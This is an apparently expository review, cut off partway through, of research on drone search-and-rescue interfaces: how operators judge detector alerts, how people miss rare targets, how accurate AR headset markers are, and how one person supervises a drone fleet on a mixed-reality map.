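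### How the cost of an inspection shaped the answers

Participants chose to ignore 77% of the alerts they answered, including 88% of the ambiguous ones and 48% of those the researchers thought deserved an inspection. The participants were rescue workers and drone pilots looking for a missing person, so one would expect them to be more cautious.

The instructions probably explain much of this. When the researchers called the buttons "Acknowledge" and "Dismiss" in pilot tests, people answered according to whether the explanation fitted the picture. To prevent this, the researchers renamed the buttons and explained at length that marking an alert would send colleagues to the place, possibly taking them away from other tasks. Participants read a reminder of what each button did before every run.

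A simple rule shows why this emphasis matters. Let *p* be the chance that the object leads to the missing person, *C* the cost of a wasted inspection and *L* the loss from ignoring a real find. Inspecting is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If an operator considers a missed find 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, any object with more than a 1% chance of being a real find is worth checking. If the ratio is only three to one, the threshold rises to 25%. The instructions drew attention to wasted trips (*C*) but gave participants no comparable reminder of missed finds (*L*), so participants may have used a much higher threshold than they would in a real search. They also couldn't ask a drone for a closer picture instead of sending people.

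For the same reason, the 48% does not measure how often participants missed people. The pictures showed clothes and rubbish as well as humans, and the two researchers, who were not rescue workers, decided which ones deserved an inspection. Some participants may have recognised an object correctly and decided it was not worth a trip. Researchers could separate the two judgements by asking participants first what the object is and then what to do about it.

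An officer at the Danish agency told the researchers that it has no fixed rules on when to inspect an object and often encourages its operators to follow their intuition. The researchers therefore expected people to disagree, but at least 70% of respondents gave the same answer on 81 of the 98 alerts that three or more people had judged. A shared habit of pressing "Ignore" would produce that agreement even if the operators saw different things in the pictures.

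### Three live videos, or a page of stills

Without alerts, the operator would have to watch the videos themselves. In another HERD study, a Danish field study with rescue professionals, the researchers concluded that an operator can keep track of at most three video feeds at a time. This agrees with Porat and colleagues' experiment, in which military operators coped with three drones when the task was simple but felt lost with four. The rescue professionals also wanted to see the drones on the map at all times because they did not fully trust them.

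Another pair of HERD researchers tried replacing live video with a single page of still pictures showing the detections from all the drones. The operator could filter the pictures by time and type of object and go through them at their own pace. Eight people, including drone operators and students, had five minutes to find six pictures of a missing person or their belongings. With one of the display's two versions, they found 4.75 on average and marked one wrong picture. The pictures came from detections, so the test covered only the review of alerts, not people the detector overlooks.

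Participants still tended to focus on some pictures and give less attention to the rest. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, and it is the main concern about marking detections in a headset.

### What markers in a headset add and what they hide

A headset can place an alert directly over the spot where the object seems to be. Most experiments on this come from military research, and none of those described here used drones. Participants searched a landscape or a room, and the software already had the targets' locations.

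Between 1999 and 2003, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ran a series of such experiments in a room that surrounded people with a projected virtual landscape. A frame or an arrow in the headset pointed out a target. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while working out how the terrain corresponded to a map. The researchers varied how reliable the markers were and how detailed the scenery was. Half the participants steered through the landscape themselves.

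Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that the markers helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) review the whole series of studies in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*. People did better with markers in the headset than with similar ones on a separate, lower display. They also overlooked small unmarked targets more often, but this loss was smaller than the gain.

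Whether the exchange pays off depends on the detector. Suppose that a marker raises the chance of finding a marked person by *g*, and lowers the chance of finding an unmarked person by *l*. If the detector marks a share *d* of the people in view, markers help overall when

*dg* > (1 − *d*)*l*, or *d* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If, to use invented figures, headset markers raise the wearer's chance of spotting a marked person by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of spotting an unmarked one by 10, the detector has to mark more than a third of the people for the wearer to benefit. A good detector easily does this in daylight, but one whose recall has collapsed at dusk does not, and any false alarms will also draw the wearer's eyes to empty ground.

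### Why a marker on the scene may narrow attention

Warden and colleagues attribute both the gain and the loss to how close together pieces of information are. Closeness helps people combine two pieces faster, such as a marker and the hillside it refers to, but it interferes when they need to concentrate on only one. A frame drawn over the hillside therefore helps people check what is inside it but hinders them when they look at everything else. Pilots have the same difficulty with displays that project flight data onto the view ahead.

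Part of the hindrance is visual, since lines and symbols can cover a small object or make it harder to pick out. People's beliefs about the markers must also matter, because Yeh found that the tunnelling depended on how reliable the markers were, and a marker covers the same part of the view whether or not it is reliable.

A separate screen may help searchers notice unmarked ground because it is less convenient than a headset. To use a mark on a tablet, a rescuer has to look up and compare rocks, trees and paths with the picture to find the place. While doing this, they see a good deal of ground that the detector did not mark. A frame shown in the headset removes that step. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Eye tracking could test it by recording how much unmarked ground people look at with each kind of display.

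Headset markers can help people find objects much faster. Warden and colleagues seated 25 people wearing a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's mixed-reality headset, in a real room and asked them to find a particular model among 32 coloured block models arranged in a half circle. Participants took 10.2 seconds on average without help, 4.9 seconds with an arrow that pointed towards the object as they turned their heads, and 6.7 seconds with a small map that highlighted the object. A picture of the object helped little, at 9.2 seconds.

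The arrow also seemed to make people more accurate. They chose the wrong object in 7.3% of trials with the arrow (about 14 mistakes) and 18.8% without any help (about 36). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the difference in speed, because the overall comparison of error rates was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085 after a standard correction).

Knowing where to look helped these people much more than a reminder of what to look for. The Danish explanations only described what to look for. The red box already showed the object's position, and the extra text gave its type and colours, which the participant could usually see, so it is not very surprising that the text made little difference.

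People were also 0.8 seconds faster on average when the aid appeared in the middle of their headset view than when they had to look down at it. The advantage came mainly from the picture of the object. The map, the most complicated of the three images, was no better in the middle. There is therefore little reason to put a detailed map across the centre of a rescuer's view, though a small arrow does no obvious harm there.

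### When the marker is wrong

In the block experiment, every marker was correct and the object was always somewhere in the room. Warden and colleagues point out that participants may have followed the arrow without checking the object, which would always have worked. A search drone's detections can be wrong, and the area it searches may not contain a target.

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) went on to study headset markers that were sometimes wrong. Wearers who carefully check every marked object lose some of the time the markers save, while those who trust the markers stay fast but accept the wrong object when a marker fails. Early results from this line of research pointed to the second problem, as accuracy dropped when the marker was wrong.

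Warden's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, reports the same automation bias in large, complex scenes. Markers made the search more efficient, especially when two kinds of marker together guided people to something outside their field of view. But people followed incorrect markers blindly, slightly more so with two markers than with one. There was also a trend towards missing an important target that was unmarked and unexpected. This trend doesn't establish an effect, but it agrees with what Yeh found more than twenty years earlier.

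The Danish participants instead rejected too many alerts by the researchers' standard, and accepted only 8% of those they should have ignored. Operators therefore don't have a fixed tendency to believe machines. In the headset experiments, people had to find a target as fast as they could and lost nothing by trusting an arrow that was usually right. In the Danish experiment, each acceptance came with a warning about its downside. A rescue service could make its operators more or less willing to accept alerts by how it words its instructions.

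### How people miss rare targets

In both kinds of experiment, targets were far more common than in a search for one person, which matters because people become worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images of overlapping, half-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

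Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. The miss rate was 12% in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic, according to Wolfe's Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The researchers had specially chosen the scans, so 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, but the two rates can be compared because the scans were the same both times.

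Real finds can be just as rare among a search drone's alerts. In the earlier example with 2,000 photographs, they made up slightly under 1%. If the operator missed 30% of them, as in Wolfe's experiment, the detector and operator together would find the person in 63% of searches, compared with 84% if the operator missed 7%.

This doesn't justify removing the detector. Without it, an operator would have to search all 2,000 photographs for a target that appears in 0.05% of them. Among the alerts, the target is about eighteen times more common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The comparison is loose because the players were looking for 78 kinds of item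 at once.

A box around the object spares the operator the search, but an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva suggests that it would not stop operators from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in its review of earlier work. Participants first picked the item in a display that looked most like the target and then decided whether it was the target. Picking the most similar item had worked well in an earlier study, even with rare targets. But when people had to make the second decision, they again missed more targets when targets were rare. A detector does the first job and the confirming operator does the second, so human confirmation seems to leave the operator with the part of the task that people do worse when targets are rare.

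Researchers disagree about how serious these misses are. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people get used to answering "no" and press the button too quickly, and that many of the misses disappear when people can correct themselves. A rescue service can easily add a button that takes the operator back to the previous alert. The Danish display let people reopen an alert and change their answer. But radiologists do more than quickly press a button when they read a breast scan, so this kind of haste probably doesn't explain all of their misses.

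Boredom may also contribute to missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search displays, of which either 10% or 50% contained a target, and linked the misses of rare targets to moments when people's thoughts had drifted. The Danish runs lasted two and a half minutes, which is hardly long enough for people's minds to wander. An operator's mind may wander after three hours of dismissing false alarms, and shorter shifts might then help more than a better display.

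Several obvious on-screen fixes have failed to get rid of the effect. Becker and colleagues list some of them, including forcing people to wait before they answer, showing them in real time which parts of a picture they have not yet looked at, and splitting the picture into two halves.

### Showing the confidence score

The Danish results give little support for using a confidence score to protect against automation bias, though it seems a natural way to show operators when to be sceptical. The participants liked the score, but nothing indicates that it made them more accurate, and they did not generally open the high-scoring alerts first. Another study that the Aalborg researchers cite found that confidence information helped people judge when to trust an AI but had little effect on their decisions.

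A service that keeps records could show, for example, how many of the last thousand alerts with a similar score were real finds. This would be more useful than the score itself, which is not the chance that an alert is right. In a search for one person, that number would nearly always be very small, and an operator who sees it on every alert may start to dismiss them all.

If a drone can take a closer picture in half a minute, a 1% chance that a blurred shape is a person may be enough to justify taking one. The display could therefore recommend a quick next step, such as "take a closer picture", and show the probability less prominently. The operator would only have to decide whether the shape could be a person, not whether it is one. None of these experiments tested such a display, and with several drones the extra flights would slow the search.

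### Checking a sample without the detector

Another proposal is to have someone check a sample of the photographs that the detector did not flag, but this is an inefficient way to find the missing person. In the example, about 1,900 photographs have no flag, and checking 100 of them takes 25 minutes. The detector misses the person in one search out of ten, and in those searches the sample has about a 5% chance of including the right photograph. The check would therefore find the person in only about one search in 200.

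Lowering the detector's threshold is a better use of review time. In the earlier table, lowering it from the middle setting to the low one adds nearly three finds per 100 searches for each 25 minutes of added review, about five times as many as the random sample would give.

A random sample is also a poor test of the detector, because almost all the photographs in it show no people, whether or not the detector works. To measure misses, a team needs photographs with people in them. It could fly the drone over volunteers lying in similar terrain, dressed like the missing person. If the detector found all 60 out of 60 volunteers, the team could be about 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one in 20 people under those conditions.

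The same photographs could help the operator. Becker and colleagues added known targets to a dull search for a letter T among Ls. Normally, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. The researchers either mixed in 50 more displays that all had a T or inserted a block of 50 in which half did, and told people afterwards whether they had been right. The 102 participants then found more of the ordinary targets, while their false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Airport security already uses a similar method, projecting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

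The added displays help more when the targets in them resemble what people are searching for. When people had to look for two different letters, the displays mainly helped them find the letter that had appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned which features to look for rather than examining more items. Pictures of hikers standing in the open in red jackets are therefore unlikely to prepare an operator to spot someone in dark clothes under a tree.

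A team with 100 false alarms and one true one would have to add about 32 planted pictures for a quarter of its alerts to show a target, as in the version with 50 scattered targets. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take about eight minutes. The display would also have to identify each planted picture as soon as the operator answered, before anyone alerted a ground team. Most of the evidence comes from students looking at letters, and the side effects are uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms increased in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with bursts of frequent targets.

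### A second reviewer

A second person could review each alert independently, and the team would follow up any alert that either reviewer accepts. In the DroneResponse scenario, by contrast, two commanders must both confirm a sighting before a boat leaves. If each reviewer misses 30% of the real alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. False alarms would increase, though. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the empty alerts, the team has to follow up almost 10% of them.

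Two people tend to overlook the same things. A body half covered by branches is hard for everyone to see, and both reviewers know that most alerts are false. If the first reviewer misses 30% of the real alerts and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 15%, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent. This may help explain why the experiments disagree. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not.

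*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases among the scans, the equivalent of planted pictures, did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read every scan. A rescue team with a spare volunteer may therefore find it simpler to add a second reviewer. An operator working alone doesn't have that option but can still use planted pictures.

How a team organises the second review probably matters as much as whether it has one. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answers, and could go through the alerts in a different order so that they are not both tired when they reach the same alerts. Giving the second reviewer only the rejected alerts would save a little time, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already dismissed every alert has good reason to expect to find nothing.

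## Showing a drone's finds in the ground team's headsets

After an operator accepts an alert, the ground team still has to find the place. Rescuers usually get directions by radio. In *RescueAR*, five police officers said they describe places by landmarks, roads and buildings, which causes trouble when several buildings have similar names. They also complained that the channel gets crowded when many people talk at once. A headset could avoid both problems by drawing a marker over the spot in the rescuer's view.

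In almost every test of such systems, a person found the object in the drone's video and placed the marker by hand. The tests therefore show how well a marker guides rescuers to something a colleague has already recognised, but provide much less evidence about alerts from a detector.

### How a pixel becomes a marker

*Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (Nalamothu, Sontha and colleagues, 2024) describes each step for VizCom-AR, a system from Saint Louis University. A remote operator watches the drone's live video and clicks on a person or object. The software treats the camera as a pinhole, so each pixel corresponds to one line of sight. It uses the drone's GPS position and the camera's direction to calculate where the clicked pixel's line meets the ground, then stores the coordinates in a shared database.

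The rescuer on the ground wears a HoloLens 2. Every five seconds, the headset fetches new points from the database over Wi-Fi. It uses its position and heading to calculate where each point lies in the wearer's view, and draws a virtual cylinder there with a label such as "victim". The cylinder is 5 metres tall for points up to 10 metres away and 2 centimetres taller for every metre beyond that. At 200 metres it is 8.8 metres tall and looks about as high as the width of a thumb held at arm's length.

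Errors enter at every step. Suppose the camera is at height *h* and looks down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal. On flat ground, the centre of the picture then lies at a distance

*d* = *h* / tan *θ*

from the point directly below the drone. A small error *ε* in the angle, measured in radians, shifts the calculated position by about

*hε* / sin²*θ*

When a drone is 100 metres up, a one-degree error in the camera's tilt moves the marker by 1.7 metres if the camera points straight down, 3.5 metres if it points 45 degrees below the horizontal, and 7 metres at 30 degrees. A wrong ground height can cause a larger error. If someone lies on a hillside 10 metres higher than the software assumes and the camera is tilted at 45 degrees, the marker appears 10 metres too far from the drone.

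To measure the error, Nalamothu and colleagues filmed a small whiteboard at a known position in an open field. The calculated position was off by 1.3 metres on average from a height of 10 metres and by 2.9 metres from 30 metres. It was off by 1.5 metres with the camera pointing straight down and by 3.6 metres at 45 degrees. This fits the formula fairly well, since the same angle error should cause twice as much position error at 45 degrees as it does straight down.

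The method is more likely to lose accuracy with height because of small errors in the camera's measured direction than because of the coarser picture, which is the researchers' explanation. The coarser picture can't be the main reason, because even the thermal camera in Nilsen's example covers only 9 centimetres per pixel from 100 metres. Search drones fly higher than 30 metres and often over slopes, so the whiteboard test probably shows the method at its best.

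Part of the error comes from the drone's own position. In *RescueAR*, the 2021 forerunner of VizCom-AR, the average error was within 2 metres with signals from at least 15 satellites, but up to 7 metres with 13. The paper also reports that 99% of positions overall were within 3 metres, which is hard to reconcile with the 7-metre figure. A fixed ground station that corrects the GPS signal could reduce this part of the error to centimetres.

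### Errors in the headset

A headset can misplace a marker even when the map position is perfect, because placement also depends on the headset's estimates of its own position and heading. If the person is 200 metres away, a heading error of 5 degrees moves the marker sideways by about 17 metres (200 × tan 5°). This error shrinks as the rescuer walks closer, but an error in the headset's position stays the same.

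If the errors are independent, their typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table assumes a 3-metre error in the person's map position, which is close to the result from 30 metres, and a 5-metre error in the headset's position, which is an invented figure.

| Distance to the person | Shift from a 5-degree heading error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 17 m | 18 m |
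| 50 m | 4 m | 7 m |
| 20 m | 2 m | 6 m |

A marker therefore gets more useful as the rescuer approaches, until the last few metres, where it may appear on the wrong side of the rescuer. At that point the rescuer should stop following it and look around.

The total error also determines how much ground the rescuer has to search before calling a find a false alarm. A circle with a radius of 6 metres covers a little over 100 square metres, which takes a minute to search on a lawn and far longer in undergrowth. A rescuer who checks only the marked spot may miss the person. *RescueAR* proposes drawing a circle of uncertainty around each marker, which is a better guide than a thin cylinder that implies an exact position.

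Markers also become inaccurate when people move. Someone drifting down a river at one metre a second travels 5 metres between updates of the VizCom-AR headset. If nobody moves the marker, it is 60 metres behind them after a minute. The police officers asked for a marker that follows a moving suspect, a feature *RescueAR* did not yet have. Showing the age of each marker would be an easier first step.

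The accuracy tests of VizCom-AR and *RescueAR* cover only the first half of this chain, from the video to the map. Neither group measured how far the marker shown in the rescuer's headset was from the object. At that stage, a heading error can be larger than all the other errors.

### VizCom-AR against the radio

Nalamothu and colleagues tested whether the whole system helps people reach a victim. Sixteen graduate students worked in pairs, one watching the drone's video and the other walking. They had to find a victim and a piece of evidence. Six-foot posters stood in for the victim and a lookalike gun for the evidence. The victim was near a unique statue in one setting and behind one of many trees in the other.

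| Setting | Radio: median time (middle half of the runs) | VizCom-AR: median time (middle half of the runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim behind one of many trees | 164 s (142–191 s) | 88 s (84–92 s) |
| Victim near a unique statue | 161 s (98–224 s) | 129 s (125–130 s) |

The headset helped most where the location was hardest to describe. Among identical trees, it nearly halved the median time compared with radio, and the times hardly varied. Near the statue, the gain was smaller and the radio times varied widely. A quarter of the radio runs there took about 98 seconds or less, faster than the typical headset run, because some pairs used the statue to describe the location.

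Each median time probably comes from only about four runs, because each pair did the task once with each tool and changed settings in between. The researchers report no statistical test of the times. Still, the difference in times among the trees is large, and the walkers also covered less ground with the headset, so chance is a less likely explanation.

The students found the headset less tiring than the radio. On the NASA questionnaire, mental demand fell from 63 to 46, effort from 59 to 36, and frustration from 60 to 24. They also rated their situation awareness higher, although the researchers did not check this with a test such as SAGAT.

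Surprisingly, the students felt they had performed better with the radio. Nalamothu and colleagues suggest that people need more training with the headset. Another possible explanation is that some students marked the wrong end of the questionnaire's performance scale, which normally runs from good to poor, the opposite of what many people expect.

The experiment measured communication under easy conditions. A six-foot poster is much easier to recognise than a muddy hiker. Every marker led to something real, so the walker never had to reject a false alarm. The walker also never had to notice a victim that the remote operator had overlooked.

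### What the police officers saw

Both papers cite support from police officers, almost certainly from the same session, since the five officers in each paper have the same ranks and the same years of service, from 15 to 40. They saw pictures and videos of the system and discussed it for an hour, but did not use it in a search. Two of them had no experience with drones.

All five officers strongly agreed that calculating positions from drone video would help their investigations, but only one strongly agreed that the system as a whole would be a valuable addition to their existing communications. The other four agreed somewhat. These answers are encouraging for an early design, but Nalamothu and colleagues overstate them when they write that the officers validated its usability.

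The officers' most useful suggestion was to let people on the scene move, delete and add markers, because officers often have to check whether evidence is really there. The ground team could then correct the drone operator's mistakes on every display at once, but a rescuer who had searched the wrong spot could also delete a real find for everyone. A safer design would keep the marker and change its label to "searched, nothing found", with the area covered and the rescuer's name.

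*RescueAR* also tested the remote operator's interface with six people, who watched a recording of a staged shooting and marked victims and evidence on the video. They gave the interface an excellent usability score of 94.6 out of 100. Four liked to pause the video before placing a marker, and two wanted to rewind it. In a live search, the drone keeps filming during a pause, so the operator must either skip that footage or catch up later. The researchers suggest playing the missed footage at higher speed, which would save time but might make a half-hidden person harder to notice.

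### The trials in Dortmund and Innsbruck

Firefighters had more influence on a system from the Technical University of Crete and Paderborn University. *Direct Communication between Drone Operators and Field Responders through Augmented Reality*, a 2026 workshop paper by Safranoglou, Ebel and colleagues, describes how they developed it with the Dortmund fire department.

The rescuer's HoloLens 2 shows the drone as a moving model with a trail behind it, together with its live video and readings such as wind speed and carbon monoxide. The drone operator can send three types of alert:

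- a manhole alert, which puts a warning marker over an open manhole, a serious danger in a flooded street
- a person alert, which sends an urgent notification and prompts the headset to plan a route to the person
- a general alert, for any other hazard or place of interest

The operator, rather than a detector, recognises the hazard in the video and presses a button to raise the alert. The system then gives the rescuer the alert's type and position, and the rescuer can open the live video to see more.

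To track the drone, the software combines GPS with odometry, an estimate of how far and in which direction the drone has moved. It gives GPS less weight when the signal is old or inaccurate. The published weight for the horizontal position is

*W* = *W*₀ / (1 + |1 − *A*|)

where *W*₀ is a base weight and *A* is the reported accuracy. If *A* is in metres, the weight is greatest at exactly 1 metre and falls on both sides. A signal accurate to 10 centimetres then counts only about half as much as one accurate to a metre, which makes no sense. The formula may contain a misprint, but it is the kind of detail that a measurement of marker errors would expose.

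Sixteen people from fire brigades and emergency agencies evaluated the system, eight in Dortmund and eight in Innsbruck. The Dortmund group worked through a simulation of a 2024 flood. The Innsbruck group used the headset during a large wildfire exercise in the Alps, where drone operators sent alerts and responders suggested targets to the operators.

Participants rated access to information at 8.38 out of 10 and trust in what the headset showed at 7.38. The System Usability Scale score was 75.33, above the usual benchmark of 68. The comparison is loose because the researchers used a ten-point response scale instead of the standard five-point one.

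Other ratings were less favourable than the researchers' summary. On what they describe as a seven-point scale, mental effort scored 5.50, reading difficulty 4.50 and confusion 4.13. The last two are slightly above the middle of the scale, though Safranoglou and colleagues call them low. In an earlier laboratory session, firefighters had said the model of the drone moved too fast to follow and asked for an arrow pointing to it.

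A trust rating of 7.38 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the markers were right, because high trust in inaccurate markers is dangerous. The researchers did not compare the headset with radio, and they do not report search times or errors.

The system's equipment would limit its use in a real disaster. It depends on stable Wi-Fi, which a flood or mountain fire could easily interrupt, and the rescuer would then need to know that the markers had stopped updating. The rescuer also has to carry a separate Android device because the headset needs an outside source of GPS. Most of the testing used simulated flights and recordings from earlier drone missions.

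### Headsets for the person flying the drone

A pilot's headset can show a detector's marks without any of the placement errors, because the marks stay inside the video. *FlightAR* (Sautenkov, Asfaw and colleagues, 2024) describes such a display, built at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Russia. The pilot wears a Meta Quest 3, which films the surroundings and shows them to the wearer. Two windows in front of this view show video from the drone's forward and downward cameras. A computer on the ground runs a detector on about 23 frames a second and draws boxes around people.

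FlightAR comes closest to showing live AI detections in AR, but pilots in the experiment did not have to judge them. Five pilots flew through two gates and landed on a platform, three times with FlightAR and three times with ordinary goggles. Every pilot landed successfully at least twice with FlightAR, compared with zero to two times with the goggles. FlightAR's downward camera probably explains much of the difference, since it showed the platform during landing and the goggles gave no such view.

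The pilots reported 16% less mental demand with FlightAR, but about the same effort and frustration. With only five people, that difference could be due to chance. The system's Wi-Fi link limited its range to about 100 metres. Sautenkov and colleagues describe no control for accepting or rejecting a box, and they plan to train the detector on rescue images.

More windows and boxes can also overload a pilot. *SafeSpect* (2025) tested an adaptive display that prioritizes the most urgent information during drone inspections of building facades. In a virtual reality simulator, it reduced mental load and improved situation awareness compared with both a flat screen and a non-adaptive AR display. The researchers propose search and rescue as a further use but did not test it. If the results carry over, an alert about a possible victim should probably displace battery and wind readings.

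In *Design and Test of an adaptive augmented reality interface to manage systems*, Naser Addin and Ozell (2021) at Polytechnique Montréal gave one person control of a group of drones. The user planned missions on a tablet and saw drone data, pictures, notifications and a 3D model of the building through a Magic Leap 1 headset. The designers began with questions from Montréal's firefighters, such as where the fire started, how many casualties there were and where each firefighter was.

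The pandemic prevented the planned tests with firefighters, so students stood in for them. They faced a large projection of a burning four-storey building while simulated drones flew around it, and tried both the headset and a computer. Naser Addin and Ozell conclude that AR could be an important tool in emergencies. Because the students stood still in front of a flat picture, the test avoided most of the position and heading errors that affect a rescuer outdoors.

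Fadelli (2021), in *An AR interface to assist human agents during critical missions*, calls the Montréal system hands-free, but its users drag windows with their hands and operate a tablet, neither of which a firefighter carrying a hose could do. The design better suits a commander outside the building, but a commander could often use an ordinary screen instead. Supervising a fleet may be a stronger reason to use a headset (see the next section).

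### Redirecting a drone by pointing

A rescuer who doubts a marker may want the drone to look at the place again, without taking out a controller or competing for the radio. Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations*, propose directing the drone by pointing. Its software finds the person's joints in the camera picture and calculates the shoulder and elbow angles. If one arm is stretched out to the side and the other is visible but not raised, the drone turns in the direction of the outstretched arm. If both arms point or neither does, it hovers.

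The researchers tested the method on public recordings of eight people giving hand signals to a drone. Without retraining, the software classified 80% of the 10,006 frames correctly. A program that always hovered would have scored 87%, because nobody was pointing left or right in 8,727 of the frames.

The software recognised about three quarters of the pointing gestures from the colour images. More seriously, it produced a false command in 19% of the frames that contained no command. Many of these frames show people giving other signals with their arms, so a rescuer standing still would probably trigger fewer false commands. But rescuers also climb, carry stretchers and wave to each other, and these movements could trigger false commands too.

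Requiring pointing to be detected in several frames in a row would remove brief mistakes, but a pose that looks like pointing in one frame usually still does a tenth of a second later. A deliberate start signal might work better.

Retraining helped much more. A modified version trained on recordings of some of the people reached 99% on the others, with almost no false commands, but it failed in simulated fog with a visibility of 10 metres. In that fog, the original method read 77% of the frames correctly when it used distance, compared with 24% when it used colour. But the researchers estimated the distances from the clear pictures before adding the fog, which a drone in real smoke could not do.

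The drone flew only in a simulator, where it started to turn a little over a second after each change of gesture. Operators did not test the system, and the people in the recordings were not trying to steer a search. The practical range is about 12 metres, so the drone has to come close before a rescuer can direct it. The gestures include no "yes" or "no", so a rescuer could turn the drone towards a suspicious object but would have to report what it was by other means.

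### Sending a detector's finds straight to the rescuers

*RescueAR* describes a scenario in which a drone's onboard computer recognises a possible victim, calculates the position and sends it directly to the commanders' map, the operator's video and the rescuer's headset. Unlike DroneResponse's river scenario, this one includes no step where a person confirms the sighting first. The researchers did not test the scenario with users.

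Showing unconfirmed detections in the headsets would save time if nearly all of them were right. But if false alarms were as common as in the earlier example with 2,000 photographs, rescuers would mostly walk to empty places, and the markers might distract them from the rest of the ground. A person should therefore normally confirm a detection before its marker appears in the headset, except when a strong detection is so close to a rescuer that checking it takes only a few steps.

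The rescuer should then get the picture that the operator confirmed, not just a cylindrical marker and the word "victim". If the rescuer arrives and finds that the shape in the picture is a log, the detection was false. If nothing nearby matches the picture, the marker is probably in the wrong place, and the search should continue around it. Without the picture, the rescuer can't tell these cases apart and may dismiss a correct detection as a false alarm because its marker was misplaced.

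None of these studies counted how often people accepted a false detection, rejected a real one or walked past a person the detector missed. Researchers could measure all three by hiding volunteers in rough terrain, running a real detector with its usual mistakes, and giving different teams unconfirmed markers, confirmed markers with pictures, or directions by radio. Some runs should include landmarks that the radio teams can refer to, because near the statue some students with a radio were faster than most students with a headset.

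## Supervising a fleet on a mixed-reality map

A person supervising a fleet of drones stays in one place, so a headset can show a small model of the site on a table instead of markers that have to line up with a real hillside. Position and heading errors then matter much less than they do for a rescuer on foot. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent system of this kind, from the group behind SafeSpect, and tests it on a simulated building inspection. The pilots were not searching and had no detections to confirm, so the test shows how well one person can keep track of many drones, but not how well that person can judge alerts at the same time.

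### The miniature and the views around it

The operator wears a Meta Quest 3 headset and holds a controller in each hand. The main view, called the Sandtable, is a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings with the drones moving around them. It shows the safety boundary around each building, the points where the drones have taken or will take photographs, and the scanned surfaces as a cloud of coloured dots. The operator can turn, move and enlarge the miniature. The selected drone appears in detail, with its heading and its camera's field of view, while the others appear as simple rings. When the operator zooms in, drones outside the enlarged part disappear from the miniature.

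The first design had only the miniature, but pilots said they also needed an overview that stayed still. The researchers added a flat overhead map and a text list of every drone's state and alerts. A control panel shows the selected drone's camera image. Warnings appear in the corner of the operator's view, and sounds announce events such as a landing or a collision risk.

In the tests, pilots relied mainly on the miniature. They used the list to respond to alerts and the flat map as a second overview. One pilot switched off the cloud of dots because it cluttered the view, and another found it confusing next to the inspection points.

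### Taking over one drone without losing the others

FleetScape has three control modes. In automatic inspection, a drone picks a nearby unfinished surface where few other drones are working and photographs it point by point. In route planning, the operator places waypoints in the miniature, and the software flies the drone along them while avoiding obstacles. The drone then returns to automatic inspection by itself. In manual control, the operator flies the drone with two joysticks.

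The operator can fly only one drone manually at a time. The others keep inspecting, resolve conflicts between their routes and fly home when their batteries run low. A drone with a serious fault, such as a lost GPS signal, holds its position until the operator deals with the fault. The drone under manual control turns yellow on both maps, and the list and the control panel show its state as "Manual", so the operator can identify it in every view.

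In an early version, as soon as the operator selected a drone, the view centred on it, turned, zoomed in and followed it. This abrupt handover let pilots start flying sooner, but they lost their overview of the mission. The final version zooms in more gently and puts a marker above the selected drone.

The miniature is least reliable when a drone loses its GPS signal, which is also the most common reason for taking manual control. One pilot said the miniature gave him the confidence to fly without looking at the live picture, but during simulated GPS failures it could be up to 3 metres from the drone's true position, a large error between two buildings. Pilots therefore used the miniature for rough positioning during these failures and the camera for precise flying.

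In early trials, a manual intervention took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation, and planning a new route took about 51 seconds. During a search, the other drones would keep sending alerts while the operator was busy. If each of 14 other drones sent one every two minutes, four or five alerts would be waiting after a manual intervention. FleetScape has no rule for handling these alerts because its drones don't search for anything. A search version would need one, such as the Bar-Ilan system's rule that a drone with a strong detection waits for the operator.

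### Six pilots and up to fifteen drones

Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each, in varying order. The site had five buildings with 532 inspection points. Pilots had to keep the drones safe and cover as many points as they could.

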